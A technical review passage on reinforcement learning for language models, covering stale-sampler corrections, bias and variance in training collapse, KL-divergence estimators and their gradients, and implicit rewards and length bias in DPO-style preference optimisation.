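PPO's failure with the stale sampler seems to contradict Marek and Ryabinin, who found that PPO coped with old data. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the denominator of the probability ratio. Their PPO used the trainer's weights from just before each batch as the denominator, so the ratio left out all the lag from earlier batches. With the sampler's old weights there instead, the clip would act on the whole lag. Li and colleagues tested that version only as part of their own method.

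Token weights also stop working once the lag is large enough. If token log-ratios are normal with mean $m$, the effective sample fraction is $e^{2m}$, which falls below one half when $m$ reaches −0.35 nats. By this formula, the fraction for a 1.7-billion-parameter model would have fallen below one half at step 14. It did so at step 11, when the mean was only −0.15, because a few tokens had very large ratios. From that step on, the model trained with capped weights moved away from the one trained without mismatch. Its deviation reached 152 by step 30, and its final accuracy was 0.5 per cent.

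The *discrepancy-lag correction* (DLC) treats the two sources separately. Let $\rho_t$ be the ratio of the current policy to the trainer's version of the old weights, $s_t$ the token's score, and $m_t$ zero if PPO's clip would drop the token and one otherwise. The update is

$$\sum_t A_t \big( m_t \rho_t s_t - C_t \big),$$

where $C_t$ is the sampler's average of $m \rho s$ over the possible next tokens. The ratio corrects the lag, and subtracting $C_t$ removes the drift caused by the numerical discrepancy. When the effective sample fraction of $\rho_t$ falls below one half, the sampler receives the trainer's current weights.

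The next table gives accuracy with a stale sampler on two larger models. The 1.7-billion-parameter results average three runs, while the eight-billion-parameter results come from one run each:

| Method | 1.7 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.4% | 35.4% |
| Training without mismatch | 57.6% | 55.3% |
| Score centering | 15.9% | 51.4% |
| Token weight, cap of 2 | 0.5% | 51.0% |
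| Capped weight, new sampler weights when needed | 36.6% | 50.4% |
| Capped weight with centering | — | 51.8% |
| DLC | 51.9% | 49.6% |
| VCPO | — | 42.6% |
| M2PO | — | 0.0% |

DLC did best on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, but Li and colleagues did not test capped weights with centering on that model. This simpler method did about as well as DLC on the smallest and largest models. They measured accuracy on only 64 problems with eight answers each, so a two-point difference in a single run is weak evidence that one method is better.

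DLC depended on sending new weights to the sampler. Without them, two of the three runs on the 1.7-billion-parameter model ended below their starting accuracy and produced answers of only about 26 tokens. The KL divergence measured on the sampler's text looked normal because the policy had shifted towards tokens that the old sampler almost never produced. In the collapsed runs, about 90 per cent of the policy's divergence from its starting point came from tokens to which the initial model had given a probability below 0.001. Reweighting the sampler's tokens cannot correct this shift, because the tokens involved are almost absent from its text.

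DLC needed to send new weights to the sampler only once in each 40-step run, but this saved no time in the experiment. A DLC step took 113 seconds, compared with 50 seconds for training that updated the sampler every step, and copying the weights took at most 1.5 seconds. Removing a redundant calculation would save about 19 seconds. The method could still help where generation is the bottleneck, but Li and colleagues tested only Countdown, with answers of at most 377 tokens. They also used plain gradient steps instead of Adam, which may change how the bias accumulates.

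### Is variance a cause or a symptom?

The effective sample size and the KL divergence both measure the distance between the policy and the sampler, but the effective sample size would probably fall well before the KL divergence spiked, whatever was moving the policy. For lognormal sequence weights, the effective sample size is a fraction $e^{-2D}$ of the number of samples, where $D$ is the KL divergence of a whole response. At 1,000 tokens, a rise in the divergence from 0.0005 to 0.002 nats per token would be barely visible on a chart scaled to fit a later spike, but it would reduce that fraction from 0.37 to 0.02.

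Several successful remedies do not show whether variance or bias causes the collapse either, because they reduce both. When Huang and colleagues lowered the learning rate tenfold, the effective sample size stayed about as high as with VCPO and training did not collapse, although the model learned more slowly. Smaller steps make each noisy update less harmful, but they also keep the policy closer to the one that generated the samples, which reduces bias. VCPO's learning-rate adjustment and sending the sampler new weights have the same two effects.

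Removing the importance weights is a better test, since a few large weights can then no longer dominate the update and cause it to fail. Neither the uncorrected policy gradient nor score centering uses these weights. With a stale sampler, the uncorrected policy gradient collapsed on all three of Li and colleagues' models and score centering fell below its starting accuracy on one, so bias can be enough to ruin training.

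The timing of the collapse in Song and colleagues' experiments also points to bias. Independent random errors partly cancel, so they move the policy a distance proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the number of updates. If these errors alone caused the collapse, a learning rate ten times lower should delay it about a hundredfold. The delay was tenfold, as expected if the updates keep pushing in the same direction. Ordinary learning also moves the policy in a consistent direction, but it does not explain the collapse by itself, because stable runs with a slightly lower learning rate went more than twice as far by the same measure.

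The best evidence that variance contributes to collapse comes from VCPO's baseline. Huang and colleagues tested it without the learning-rate adjustment, and training stayed stable with $k = 10$. Training eventually collapsed when they used a baseline whose estimate of gradient size took less compute. With exact weights, a fixed baseline changes the variance of the update but not its average. The test doesn't completely isolate variance, because the weights were capped and the baseline came from the same batch, so the average update also changed somewhat.

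The two accounts probably describe different methods. Huang and colleagues multiplied ratios over whole responses, which could reach 2,048 tokens in most of their tasks and 12,288 in the tool-use task, so a few responses could dominate. Token weights and unweighted updates have much less variance but leave more bias to accumulate. High variance and bias can also combine. In Li and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter run, the heavy tail made the cap act on more tokens, which brought back bias that the weights had been removing.

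Changing only the batch size would separate the causes more clearly. Using four times as many responses per update, with the same learning rate and lag, would halve the random error and leave the bias nearly the same. Collapse should then come later or not at all if variance causes it, but at about the same step if bias does.

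## Estimating the KL penalty from log-ratios

The KL penalty depends on the policy's divergence from the reference policy:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[ \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \Big].$$

Calculating the KL divergence exactly would require summing over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ responses of 100 tokens, so software estimates the average log-ratio from responses that the policy has generated. Differentiating an accurate estimate can still give the wrong gradient, because changing the policy also changes which responses it generates.

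### Three estimators

Let $r = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$, with the policy now in the denominator. Three common estimators, which John Schulman described in a 2020 blog post, are

$$k_1 = -\log r, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log r)^2, \qquad k_3 = r - 1 - \log r.$$

The first estimator, $k_1$, is the log-ratio. It is correct on average, but individual values can be negative, even though a KL divergence cannot be. The third, $k_3$, adds the control variate $r - 1$, which averages zero under the policy if the policy can produce everything that the reference policy can. A control variate reduces variance when its errors tend to cancel those of the original estimate. Since $\log r \leq r - 1$, $k_3$ is never negative. The second, $k_2$, is also never negative, but it is biased and approximates the divergence only when the two policies are close.

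If $\log r$ is normal with variance $v$, its mean must be $-v/2$ for $r$ to average one. The estimators then have these properties:

| Estimator | Mean | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | $v/2$ | 0 | $v$ |
| $k_2$ | $v/2 + v^2/8$ | $v^2/8$ | $v^2/2 + v^3/4$ |
| $k_3$ | $v/2$ | 0 | $e^v - 1 - v$ |

For a single token with $v = 0.0025$, the divergence is 0.00125 nats. The standard deviation of $k_1$ is 0.05, which is 40 times the divergence, while that of $k_2$ and $k_3$ is 0.0018. As $v$ grows, the exponential term in $k_3$ dominates its variance, and $k_3$ becomes noisier than $k_1$ once the divergence exceeds about 0.63 nats.

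In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) simulated a choice among 100 options in which the two policies' logits differed by random amounts with a standard deviation of 1. This gives a divergence of about 0.5 nats, just below the crossover, and $k_3$ was indeed more accurate than $k_1$. With few samples $k_2$ also beat $k_1$, but its bias kept it from improving as the sample grew.

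Heavy tails affect the estimators very differently. Suppose that at some position the policy gives one token a probability of 0.0005 and the reference policy gives it 0.5, so $r = 1{,}000$. If they agree on the relative probabilities of all other tokens, the true divergence is 0.689 nats:

| Estimator | Any other token | Token with $r = 1{,}000$ | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
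| $k_1$ | 0.693 | −6.9 | 0.689 | 0.17 |
| $k_2$ | 0.240 | 23.9 | 0.252 | 0.53 |
| $k_3$ | 0.193 | 992 | 0.689 | 22 |

The rare token appears on average once in 2,000 draws but accounts for 72 per cent of the mean of $k_3$. About 78 per cent of batches with 500 draws at this position would not contain it, and the average of $k_3$ over those batches would be 0.193, less than a third of the true value. The tail of $k_3$ is as heavy as that of $r$, while $k_1$ contains only the logarithm of $r$.

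The standard deviation of $k_3$ also depends on whether software applies it to whole responses or to single tokens. For 1,000 independent tokens with $v = 0.0025$ each, the divergence is 1.25 nats. The standard deviation of $k_1$ is 1.6 either way. For $k_3$ it is 2.9 on the whole response but only 0.06 when the software calculates $k_3$ for each token and adds the results, as GRPO does.

### Summing exactly over the next token

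A model calculates probabilities for every possible next token, but $k_1$ uses only the one it sampled. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, use all of them:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{v} \pi(v \mid h_t) \log \frac{\pi(v \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid h_t)}.$$

The policy still generates the response, including the prefixes $h_t$, but each position contributes an exact divergence. Replacing a random quantity with its average given what came before is called Rao-Blackwellisation. It leaves the mean unchanged and cannot increase the variance. In terms of the earlier split of a log-ratio into noise and drift, the exact sum removes the noise and keeps the drift. The resulting estimate is also never negative.

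Amini and colleagues tested the estimators on GPT-2, which they had trained with DPO to write positive film reviews. They took 512 prompts of two to eight tokens and generated 4,000 continuations of each. The standard deviations below are for the average over all the prompts:

| Estimator | Mean estimate | One response per prompt | Ten responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 6.76 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
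| $k_3$, whole response | 6.28 | 2.54 | 0.79 |
| Rao-Blackwellised | 6.76 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

The Rao-Blackwellised estimator had roughly half the variance of $k_1$, about the same reduction as doubling the number of responses would give. The noise in $k_3$ was 16 times that of $k_1$, as expected at a divergence so far above 0.63 nats. Adjusting the weight of the control variate to minimise the variance removed this extra noise but gave no visible improvement over $k_1$.

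In theory, the mean of $k_3$ should also be 6.76. Amini and colleagues attribute the shortfall to numerical instability, but incomplete sampling could also explain it. The gap of 0.48 means that $r$ averaged about 0.52 instead of one. The trained policy rarely produced the negative reviews that the original model favoured, so even 4,000 continuations may have missed many of those with the largest ratios.

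They then used the estimators to calculate the gradient of the penalty during reinforcement learning, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. Over five repeated runs, reward and KL divergence varied widely with $k_1$, while the Rao-Blackwellised version consistently gave high reward at moderate divergence. They also trained 18 models with each estimator at penalty strengths from 0.01 to 0.1. A model lies on the reward–KL frontier if no other model has both a higher reward and a lower divergence. Rao-Blackwellised training produced 76 per cent of the models on the joint frontier and 95 per cent of those with divergences below 5 nats. Both shares were statistically significant.

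This is good evidence that noise in the penalty matters, but GPT-2 is far smaller than the models in the previous sections and the reviews are short. The poor result for $k_3$ does not apply to GRPO, because Amini and colleagues applied it to whole responses.

### The value and the gradient

Training needs the gradient of the divergence, which has two parts. Let $k$ be any estimator with the correct mean and let $s = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the score of the sampled response. By the product rule,

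$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[k] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\nabla_\theta k]}_{\text{estimate in the loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[k\, s]}_{\text{estimate in the reward}}.$$

If the estimate is a term in the loss, the software differentiates it but treats the sampled response as fixed, which gives only the first part of the gradient. If the software subtracts the estimate from the reward, it treats the estimate as a constant, which gives only the second part.

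Since $\nabla \log r = -s$ and $\nabla r = -rs$, the loss gradients are easy to work out:

| Estimator in the loss | Gradient | Coefficient of $s$ at $r = 1{,}000$ | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | $s$ | 1 | 0 |
| $k_2$ | $-\log r \cdot s$ | −6.9 | $\nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ |
| $k_3$ | $(1 - r)\, s$ | −999 | $\nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$ |

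The first average is zero because scores average zero under the policy, so putting $k_1$ in the loss adds noise to the update without restraining the policy. The second part, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[-\log r \cdot s]$, is therefore the whole gradient of $\mathbb{E}_\pi[k_1]$. Putting $k_2$ in the loss gives exactly this gradient in expectation, so $k_2$ has an unbiased gradient even though it is a biased estimator of the KL value.

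For $k_3$, multiplying the policy's probabilities by $r$ turns them into the reference policy's:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[(1-r)\,s] = -\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y) = \nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi).$$

This is the divergence in the opposite direction, though papers disagree about which direction to call "reverse". Tang and Munos point out that the restraining effect comes entirely from the control variate, $r - 1$. Doubling it would leave the mean of the estimate unchanged but double the strength of the penalty.

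Without a reward, the reference policy minimises the KL divergence in both directions, but with a reward the two directions lead to different policies. Suppose the reference policy gives a correct and a wrong answer equal probability, their rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta = 0.1$. With the intended divergence, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{R/\beta}$ and gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.00005. With the opposite divergence, the best policy is $\beta \pi_{\text{ref}}/(\lambda - R)$, where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one, and the wrong answer has a probability of 0.05.

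When the estimate is in the reward, $k_1$ gives the correct gradient. The average gradient of $k_3$ for a single token is instead

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[k_3\, s] = \nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi).$$

The two terms nearly cancel when the policies are close, so they do little to keep the policy near the reference. When the policies are far apart, the second term can push the policy further away. In the example with $r = 1{,}000$, $k_3$ subtracts $992\beta$ from the reward for producing a token that is 1,000 times as likely under the reference policy as under the current one. With $k_1$, the same token adds $6.9\beta$ to the reward.

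*EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) corrects the gradients of $k_1$ and $k_3$ by multiplying each estimator by the policy's probability divided by a frozen copy of that probability. This factor equals one, so the estimator's value does not change, but differentiating the factor adds the missing term $k\,s$ to the gradient.

### Penalties on tokens and on whole responses

An early token also affects the divergence at later positions by changing the text that follows. The full gradient for a response therefore multiplies each token's score by all the log-ratios from that token onward:

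$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[ \sum_t \Big( \sum_{u \geq t} -\log r_u \Big) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t) \Big].$$

Differentiating $k_2$ for each token gives only the terms with $u = t$. Suppose the policy's first token decides whether it answers in English or in a language that the reference policy rarely uses. A token-level penalty restrains that choice only through the first token's own log-ratio, while the full gradient also counts the divergence in the rest of the answer. But the full sum is noisier, since one token's score may be multiplied by the sum of thousands of later log-ratios.

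Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with fresh responses of up to 1,024 tokens. They compared two estimators in two positions, at penalty strengths of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1:

| Estimator and position | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | Full gradient of the intended divergence | Stable |
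| $k_1$ in the loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| $k_3$ in the reward | Intended gradient minus the opposite one at each token | Partial or complete collapse at every strength |
| $k_3$ in the loss | Opposite divergence at each token | Stable |

With $k_1$ in the loss, the Llama model was unstable at three of the four penalty strengths. The $k_1$ term's gradient is zero on average, so Shah and colleagues suggest that the noise it adds caused the instability.

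With $\beta = 0.05$, $k_1$ in the reward did better than $k_3$ in the loss. The relative improvement on two mathematics tests averaged 6 per cent for Qwen and 16 per cent for Llama. On three science tests outside the training subject, it averaged 19 and 4 per cent. Shah and colleagues conclude that training should use the unbiased gradient by default. However, the two methods differ in both the direction of the divergence and the treatment of later tokens, and the same $\beta$ may not restrain the policy equally in both. Lower values of $\beta$ gave better accuracy with either method, so part of the difference could come from a weaker effective penalty.

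Tang and Munos avoid this last problem by comparing reward at the same measured divergence. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with a much weaker penalty of 0.001. Training with $k_3$ in the loss gave almost the same trade-off between reward and divergence as training with the correct token-level gradient. They suggest this is because the two directions of the divergence are nearly equal when the policy stays close to the reference policy.

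The difference was large when the policies started far apart. In on-policy distillation, a student model generates responses and learns to match a teacher's probabilities, so the KL divergence is the whole objective. Tang and Munos tested this with a 70-billion-parameter teacher and an 8-billion-parameter student. With $k_3$ in the loss, the intended divergence barely fell, whereas the correct token-level gradient reduced it. The full gradient reduced it faster, especially when they added a baseline or dropped the log-ratios of earlier tokens, which contribute only noise.

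For reasoning models and agents, Zhang and Ba instead recommend a token-level penalty in the loss, because the full sum is unhelpful for long responses when the reward is already reliable. On question answering with a search engine, GRPO with a token-level penalty averaged 31.2 per cent, compared with 10.6 per cent for WARP, a separate training method that penalises whole responses. Other differences between the methods may explain the gap. The full gradient may work for the responses of Shah and colleagues but be too noisy for much longer ones. A fair test of this would vary only the response length and the form of the penalty.

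### When the responses are stale

All these averages assume that the responses come from the current policy. If they come from an older policy, an unbiased estimate needs importance weighting, which adds variance on long responses. Rao-Blackwellisation only partly avoids this problem. It can use the current policy's exact next-token probabilities, but the prefixes still come from the older policy.

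Using an exact sum over next tokens can also introduce an error in PPO. PPO software commonly weights the log-ratio between the old policy and the reference policy by the ratio of the current policy to the old one. Amini and colleagues warn against simply replacing that log-ratio with an exact sum over the old policy's next tokens, which has the wrong mean because the penalty needs an average over the current policy's next tokens.

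Tang and Munos note that a squared log-ratio penalty on whole responses leaves the optimal policy unchanged on stale data, and they cite work showing that no other penalty has this property. This is because, at the optimum, the reward minus $\beta$ times the log-ratio is the same for every response to a prompt, as in the derivation of the unweighted update. With the squared penalty and a baseline equal to that constant, every response then has a zero gradient, whichever model wrote it.

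Shah and colleagues tested the same four combinations without exact correction in asynchronous training, at a penalty strength of 0.005. On Countdown, training was unstable in three cases: with no penalty, with $k_1$ in the loss, and with $k_3$ in the reward. It was stable with either $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss, at all three levels of staleness they tried. A biased penalty can therefore still stabilise training if it pulls the policy towards the reference policy. The penalty may also need to be strong enough, since a strength of 0.001 did not prevent collapse when Huang and colleagues tried it in a different asynchronous system.

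### Top-k estimators

Computing the exact sum over next tokens requires the full distributions of both models at every position. Modern vocabularies typically have 130,000 to 260,000 tokens, so storing these distributions takes a lot of memory. Several 2026 papers calculate the sum exactly for the $k$ most likely tokens and approximate the rest.

Dropping the tail is risky because moving probability into it can push the truncated sum below zero. For a fixed list of tokens, the sum of $\pi \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is smallest when the policy gives each token $1/e$, or about 37 per cent, of its reference probability. If the listed tokens have a total reference probability of 0.98, the sum is zero when the policies match and −0.36 at its minimum, where the tail holds 64 per cent of the policy's probability. *Tail-Aware Top-$k$ On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that training on this truncated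 sum collapses.

A safer method treats the whole tail as one token. *Contrastive Reinforced Policy Optimization via Privileged Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the exact error:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = D_{\text{pooled}} + \pi_{\text{tail}}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde\pi \,\|\, \tilde\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\pi_{\text{tail}}$ is the policy's total tail probability and the tildes mark the distributions within the tail. The pooled estimate is never too high. If the tail has a probability of 0.02 and an internal divergence of 0.5 nats, the estimate is too low by 0.01. This is negligible in distillation from a very different teacher, but it could be nearly the whole divergence at a position where the two models agree closely on the listed tokens.

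Zhang and Ba draw one extra token from the tail and weight its log-ratio by the tail's total probability. They also correct the gradient, which would otherwise push probability from the listed tokens into the tail. The estimate and its gradient are then unbiased for any $k$.

They trained a three-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine. In each case below, the reference policy was a moving average of the policy's past weights. The figures are average accuracy on seven datasets:

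| Penalty | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| $k_3$ in the loss | 34.8% |
| Top-k, intended direction | 36.4% |
| Top-k, intended direction, with an extra push towards the tail | 42.5% |
| Top-k, opposite direction | 42.3% |
| Top-k, opposite direction, tail dropped | 42.2% |

The methods in the first and fourth rows have the same average gradient at a given prefix, so the gain of 7.5 points suggests that lower variance helps. The method in the second row has the correct gradient for the usual objective but did much worse than the one in the fourth. Zhang and Ba found that penalising the opposite divergence kept the policy's choices more varied for most of training. An unbiased gradient of the standard penalty is therefore not always the most useful one, although Zhang and Ba report only one score per method and tested only one model on this task.

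The last row is consistent with the collapse that *Tail-Aware Top-$k$ On-Policy Distillation* describes. In the opposite direction, the truncated sum adds up $\pi_{\text{ref}} \log(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi)$ over the reference policy's most likely tokens, and it falls when the policy makes those tokens more likely. Minimising it with the tail dropped therefore does not push probability into the tail.

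The sampled response can also supply the tail token. *Unbiased Top-$k$ Estimation for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses the response's own token for the correction, so each position needs only $k + 1$ tokens. However, this token is usually in the top $k$, in which case it gives no information about the tail. *Tail-Aware Top-$k$ On-Policy Distillation* criticises Zhang and Ba's estimator for this reason, because most positions would use the truncated sum alone. Its own estimator starts from the pooled estimate and uses the sampled token only to correct the remaining error. Zhang and Ba's main method draws a separate tail token at every position, so the criticism applies only to a variant they also tested. In their experiments, reusing the response's token lowered accuracy only from 42.5 to 41.6 per cent.

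## The scale and spread of implicit rewards in direct preference optimisation

In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the log-ratios of long responses vary by several nats, and this variation enters the margin between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses. DPO uses no importance weights, however, so one long response cannot be given a weight in the thousands.

### From the KL penalty to an implicit reward

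For a known reward $r(x,y)$, the KL-penalised objective for one prompt is $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$. Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

$$-\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[ \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}} \Big] = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

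The constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities of $\pi^*$ sum to one. Only the KL divergence depends on $\pi$, and it reaches its minimum of zero at $\pi = \pi^*$. Taking the logarithm of $\pi^*$ and multiplying by $\beta$ links the log-ratio to the reward:

$$\beta\, \big[ \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \big] = r(x,y) - \beta \log Z(x).$$

Rafailov and colleagues rearrange this equation to express the reward in terms of the policy. Every policy is optimal for some reward, so fitting that reward to preference data trains the policy directly.

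The implicit reward is the left-hand side, which differs from the reward by a constant that depends only on the prompt. Suppose that $\beta = 1$ and the reference policy gives two answers equal probability. Under the optimal policy, an answer with a reward of 1 has an implicit reward of +0.38 if the other answer's reward is 0. Its implicit reward falls to 0 if the other answer's reward is 1, and to −0.62 if the other's is 2. The raw values therefore show how an answer compares with the alternatives for its own prompt, and it would be a mistake to use them to rank answers to different prompts.

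Within a pair, the constant does no harm. DPO assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. Both rewards contain $\beta \log Z(x)$, so it cancels. If $S_w$ and $S_l$ are the two responses' log-ratios to the reference policy, the margin and the loss are

$$m = \beta\,(S_w - S_l), \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(m).$$

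### A bounded weight

Differentiating the loss gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, \sigma(-m)\, \big[ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \big].$$

Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\sigma(-m)$. This weight is large when the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly and small when they already rank it correctly by a wide margin. The table compares it, for $\beta = 0.1$, with the exponential of the same log-ratio difference:

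| Log-ratio difference $S_w - S_l$ | Margin | DPO weight $\sigma(-m)$ | Exponential of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −2.0 | 0.88 | 0.000000002 |
| −5 | −0.5 | 0.62 | 0.007 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| +5 | +0.5 | 0.38 | 148 |
| +20 | +2.0 | 0.12 | 485 million |

The DPO weight never leaves the range from 0 to 1, however long the responses are.

The bound does not protect against wrong labels. A mislabelled pair with a margin of −3 has a weight of 0.95, 20 times that of a correctly ranked pair with a margin of +3. The gradient itself can also be large, because it sums the gradients of all the tokens in each response.

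### How noise enters the margin

An ordinary language model computes the log-probability of a response exactly, apart from rounding, whereas a diffusion language model must estimate it. For the ordinary model, noise in the margin therefore means differences between log-ratios that are unrelated to quality, such as those caused by a change in how often the policy uses a particular phrase.

Suppose the preferred response has 200 tokens, the rejected one has 400, and token log-ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.3. The variance of the log-ratio difference is $600 \times 0.3^2 = 54$, so its standard deviation is about 7.3 nats. With $\beta = 0.1$, this adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.73 to the margin. If quality contributes 0.5 to the margin, the noise reverses the ranking in about a quarter of such pairs. The gradient weight typically ranges from 0.23 to 0.56,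 whereas without noise it would be 0.38. If the logarithm of an importance weight had a variance of 54, the effective sample fraction would be about $3.5 \times 10^{-24}$ in the lognormal model.

Changing $\beta$ does not separate quality from noise, because it multiplies both. It does change how quickly the weight falls as the log-ratios grow.

Correlation between the log-ratios of tokens can matter more than response length. If the log-ratios of any two tokens in a response have a correlation of only 0.01, the variance of a $T$-token log-ratio becomes $T s^2 (1 + 0.01(T-1))$, where $s$ is the standard deviation for one token. The standard deviation of the difference then rises from 7.3 to 15.3 nats. A general shift in style could produce such a correlation, since it moves the log-ratios of many tokens in the same direction.

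Correlation between the two responses has the opposite effect, because the shared part cancels in the subtraction. In the same example, a correlation of 0.5 between the two log-ratios reduces the standard deviation from 15.3 to 11.6 nats. A shared opening cancels exactly. If the first 100 tokens of both responses are identical and the remaining tokens are independent, the standard deviation is 6 nats instead of 7.3.

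### A ceiling without a floor

The log-ratio of a response has an upper limit but no lower one. A probability cannot exceed one, so

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \leq -\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

A token with a reference probability of 0.99 can add at most 0.01 nats to a response's log-probability ratio, but it can subtract an unlimited amount. If a response has 800 such tokens and 200 tokens with a reference probability of 0.5, its log-probability ratio can reach at most about 147 nats, of which the 800 likely tokens contribute only 8. Any one of those 800 tokens could lower the ratio by more than 8 nats if the policy made it unlikely enough.

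The margin can therefore grow without limit only if the rejected response's probability approaches zero. The preferred response's probability can fall during training even as the margin grows.

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that deterministic preferences push the implicit reward margin $m$ towards infinity. If people always prefer one answer to another, the Bradley–Terry model can match them only with an infinite difference in reward. The loss $-\log \sigma(m)$ keeps falling as the margin grows, so it has no finite minimum for any positive $\beta$. The gradient weight shrinks as the margin grows, which slows the growth but never stops it. Most preference datasets have one label per pair, which makes every preference look deterministic even when people would often disagree.

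Their alternative, *identity preference optimisation* (IPO), replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

$$\Big( S_w - S_l - \frac{1}{2\tau} \Big)^2,$$

where $\tau$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. With $\tau = 0.1$, the loss is smallest when the log-ratio difference is 5 nats, and a larger difference increases it. If several people label the same pair, the two losses have their minima at these differences:

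| Share who prefer the first answer | DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | IPO, $\tau = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 nats | 1.0 nat |
| 90% | 22 nats | 4.0 nats |
| 99% | 46 nats | 4.9 nats |
| 100% | Infinite | 5.0 nats |

IPO has a finite target, which DPO lacks, but it loses DPO's bound on the weight of each pair. It weights each pair's gradient in proportion to the distance from the target, so a pair with a difference of −45 nats gets ten times the weight of a pair at zero. Under DPO, it would get at most twice the weight. The noise of 7.3 nats in the example is also larger than the 5-nat target, so much of IPO's gradient would go toward shrinking differences unrelated to quality.

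### Adding a chi-square penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, keep the logistic loss but change the penalty behind it. Their method, χPO, adds a chi-square divergence from the reference policy to the KL divergence. If $z$ is the sequence ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, repeating the derivation gives an implicit reward of

$$\beta\,(z + \log z)$$

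plus a constant for the prompt. The extra term makes high ratios much more expensive. Suppose one answer has a ratio of 1 and another deserves a reward higher by 1, with $\beta = 0.1$. Under the KL penalty alone, the better answer's ratio must be $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, while χPO needs a ratio of only 8.8. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that χPO can compete with any policy whose responses the data cover well, while DPO needs the data to cover a wider range of policies.

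Deterministic preferences remain a problem even with the chi-square term, because an infinite margin still minimises the logistic loss. The theoretical version of the method therefore also clips the margin, so a pair stops contributing to the gradient once its margin reaches the limit.

The term also puts the exponentiated log-ratio back into training. The 400-token response in the earlier example has a log-ratio with a standard deviation of 6 nats. At one standard deviation above zero, its sequence ratio is about 400 and its implicit reward is 41, compared with 0.6 under DPO. If this is the rejected response, the coefficient on the gradient of its log-probability is about 400 times larger than in DPO. A policy that χPO has kept close to the reference should rarely produce such ratios, but in long responses even a little noise per token can add up to a very large ratio, and the clip has to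 remove these outliers.

### Does length raise the implicit reward?

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on dialogue and summaries of Reddit posts. Preferred responses in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones, at 79.6 versus 75.7 tokens for dialogue and 37.9 versus 35.2 for summaries. The DPO models nevertheless wrote answers about twice as long on average as those in the data. Lower $\beta$ led to longer answers.

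Park and colleagues then measured how much of the variance in implicit reward was explained by response length. Length explained little or none of it on responses from the preference data, but 30 to 46 per cent on answers the trained policies wrote. They conclude that DPO, like an ordinary reward model, is biased towards length on text unlike its training data.

Length would explain part of the variation in log-ratios even if DPO did not favour long answers. The average log-ratio on a policy's own responses is its KL divergence from the reference policy, which is positive and accumulates with each token. Suppose the divergence is 0.05 nats per token and answers average 200 tokens with a standard deviation of 60. Differences in length then give the log-ratio a variance of 9, and random variation between tokens adds about 20, so length explains 31 per cent of the total. The percentage was also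 high for models that Park and colleagues had trained with a length penalty, which fits this explanation. The doubling of answer length is better evidence than this percentage that DPO favours long answers.

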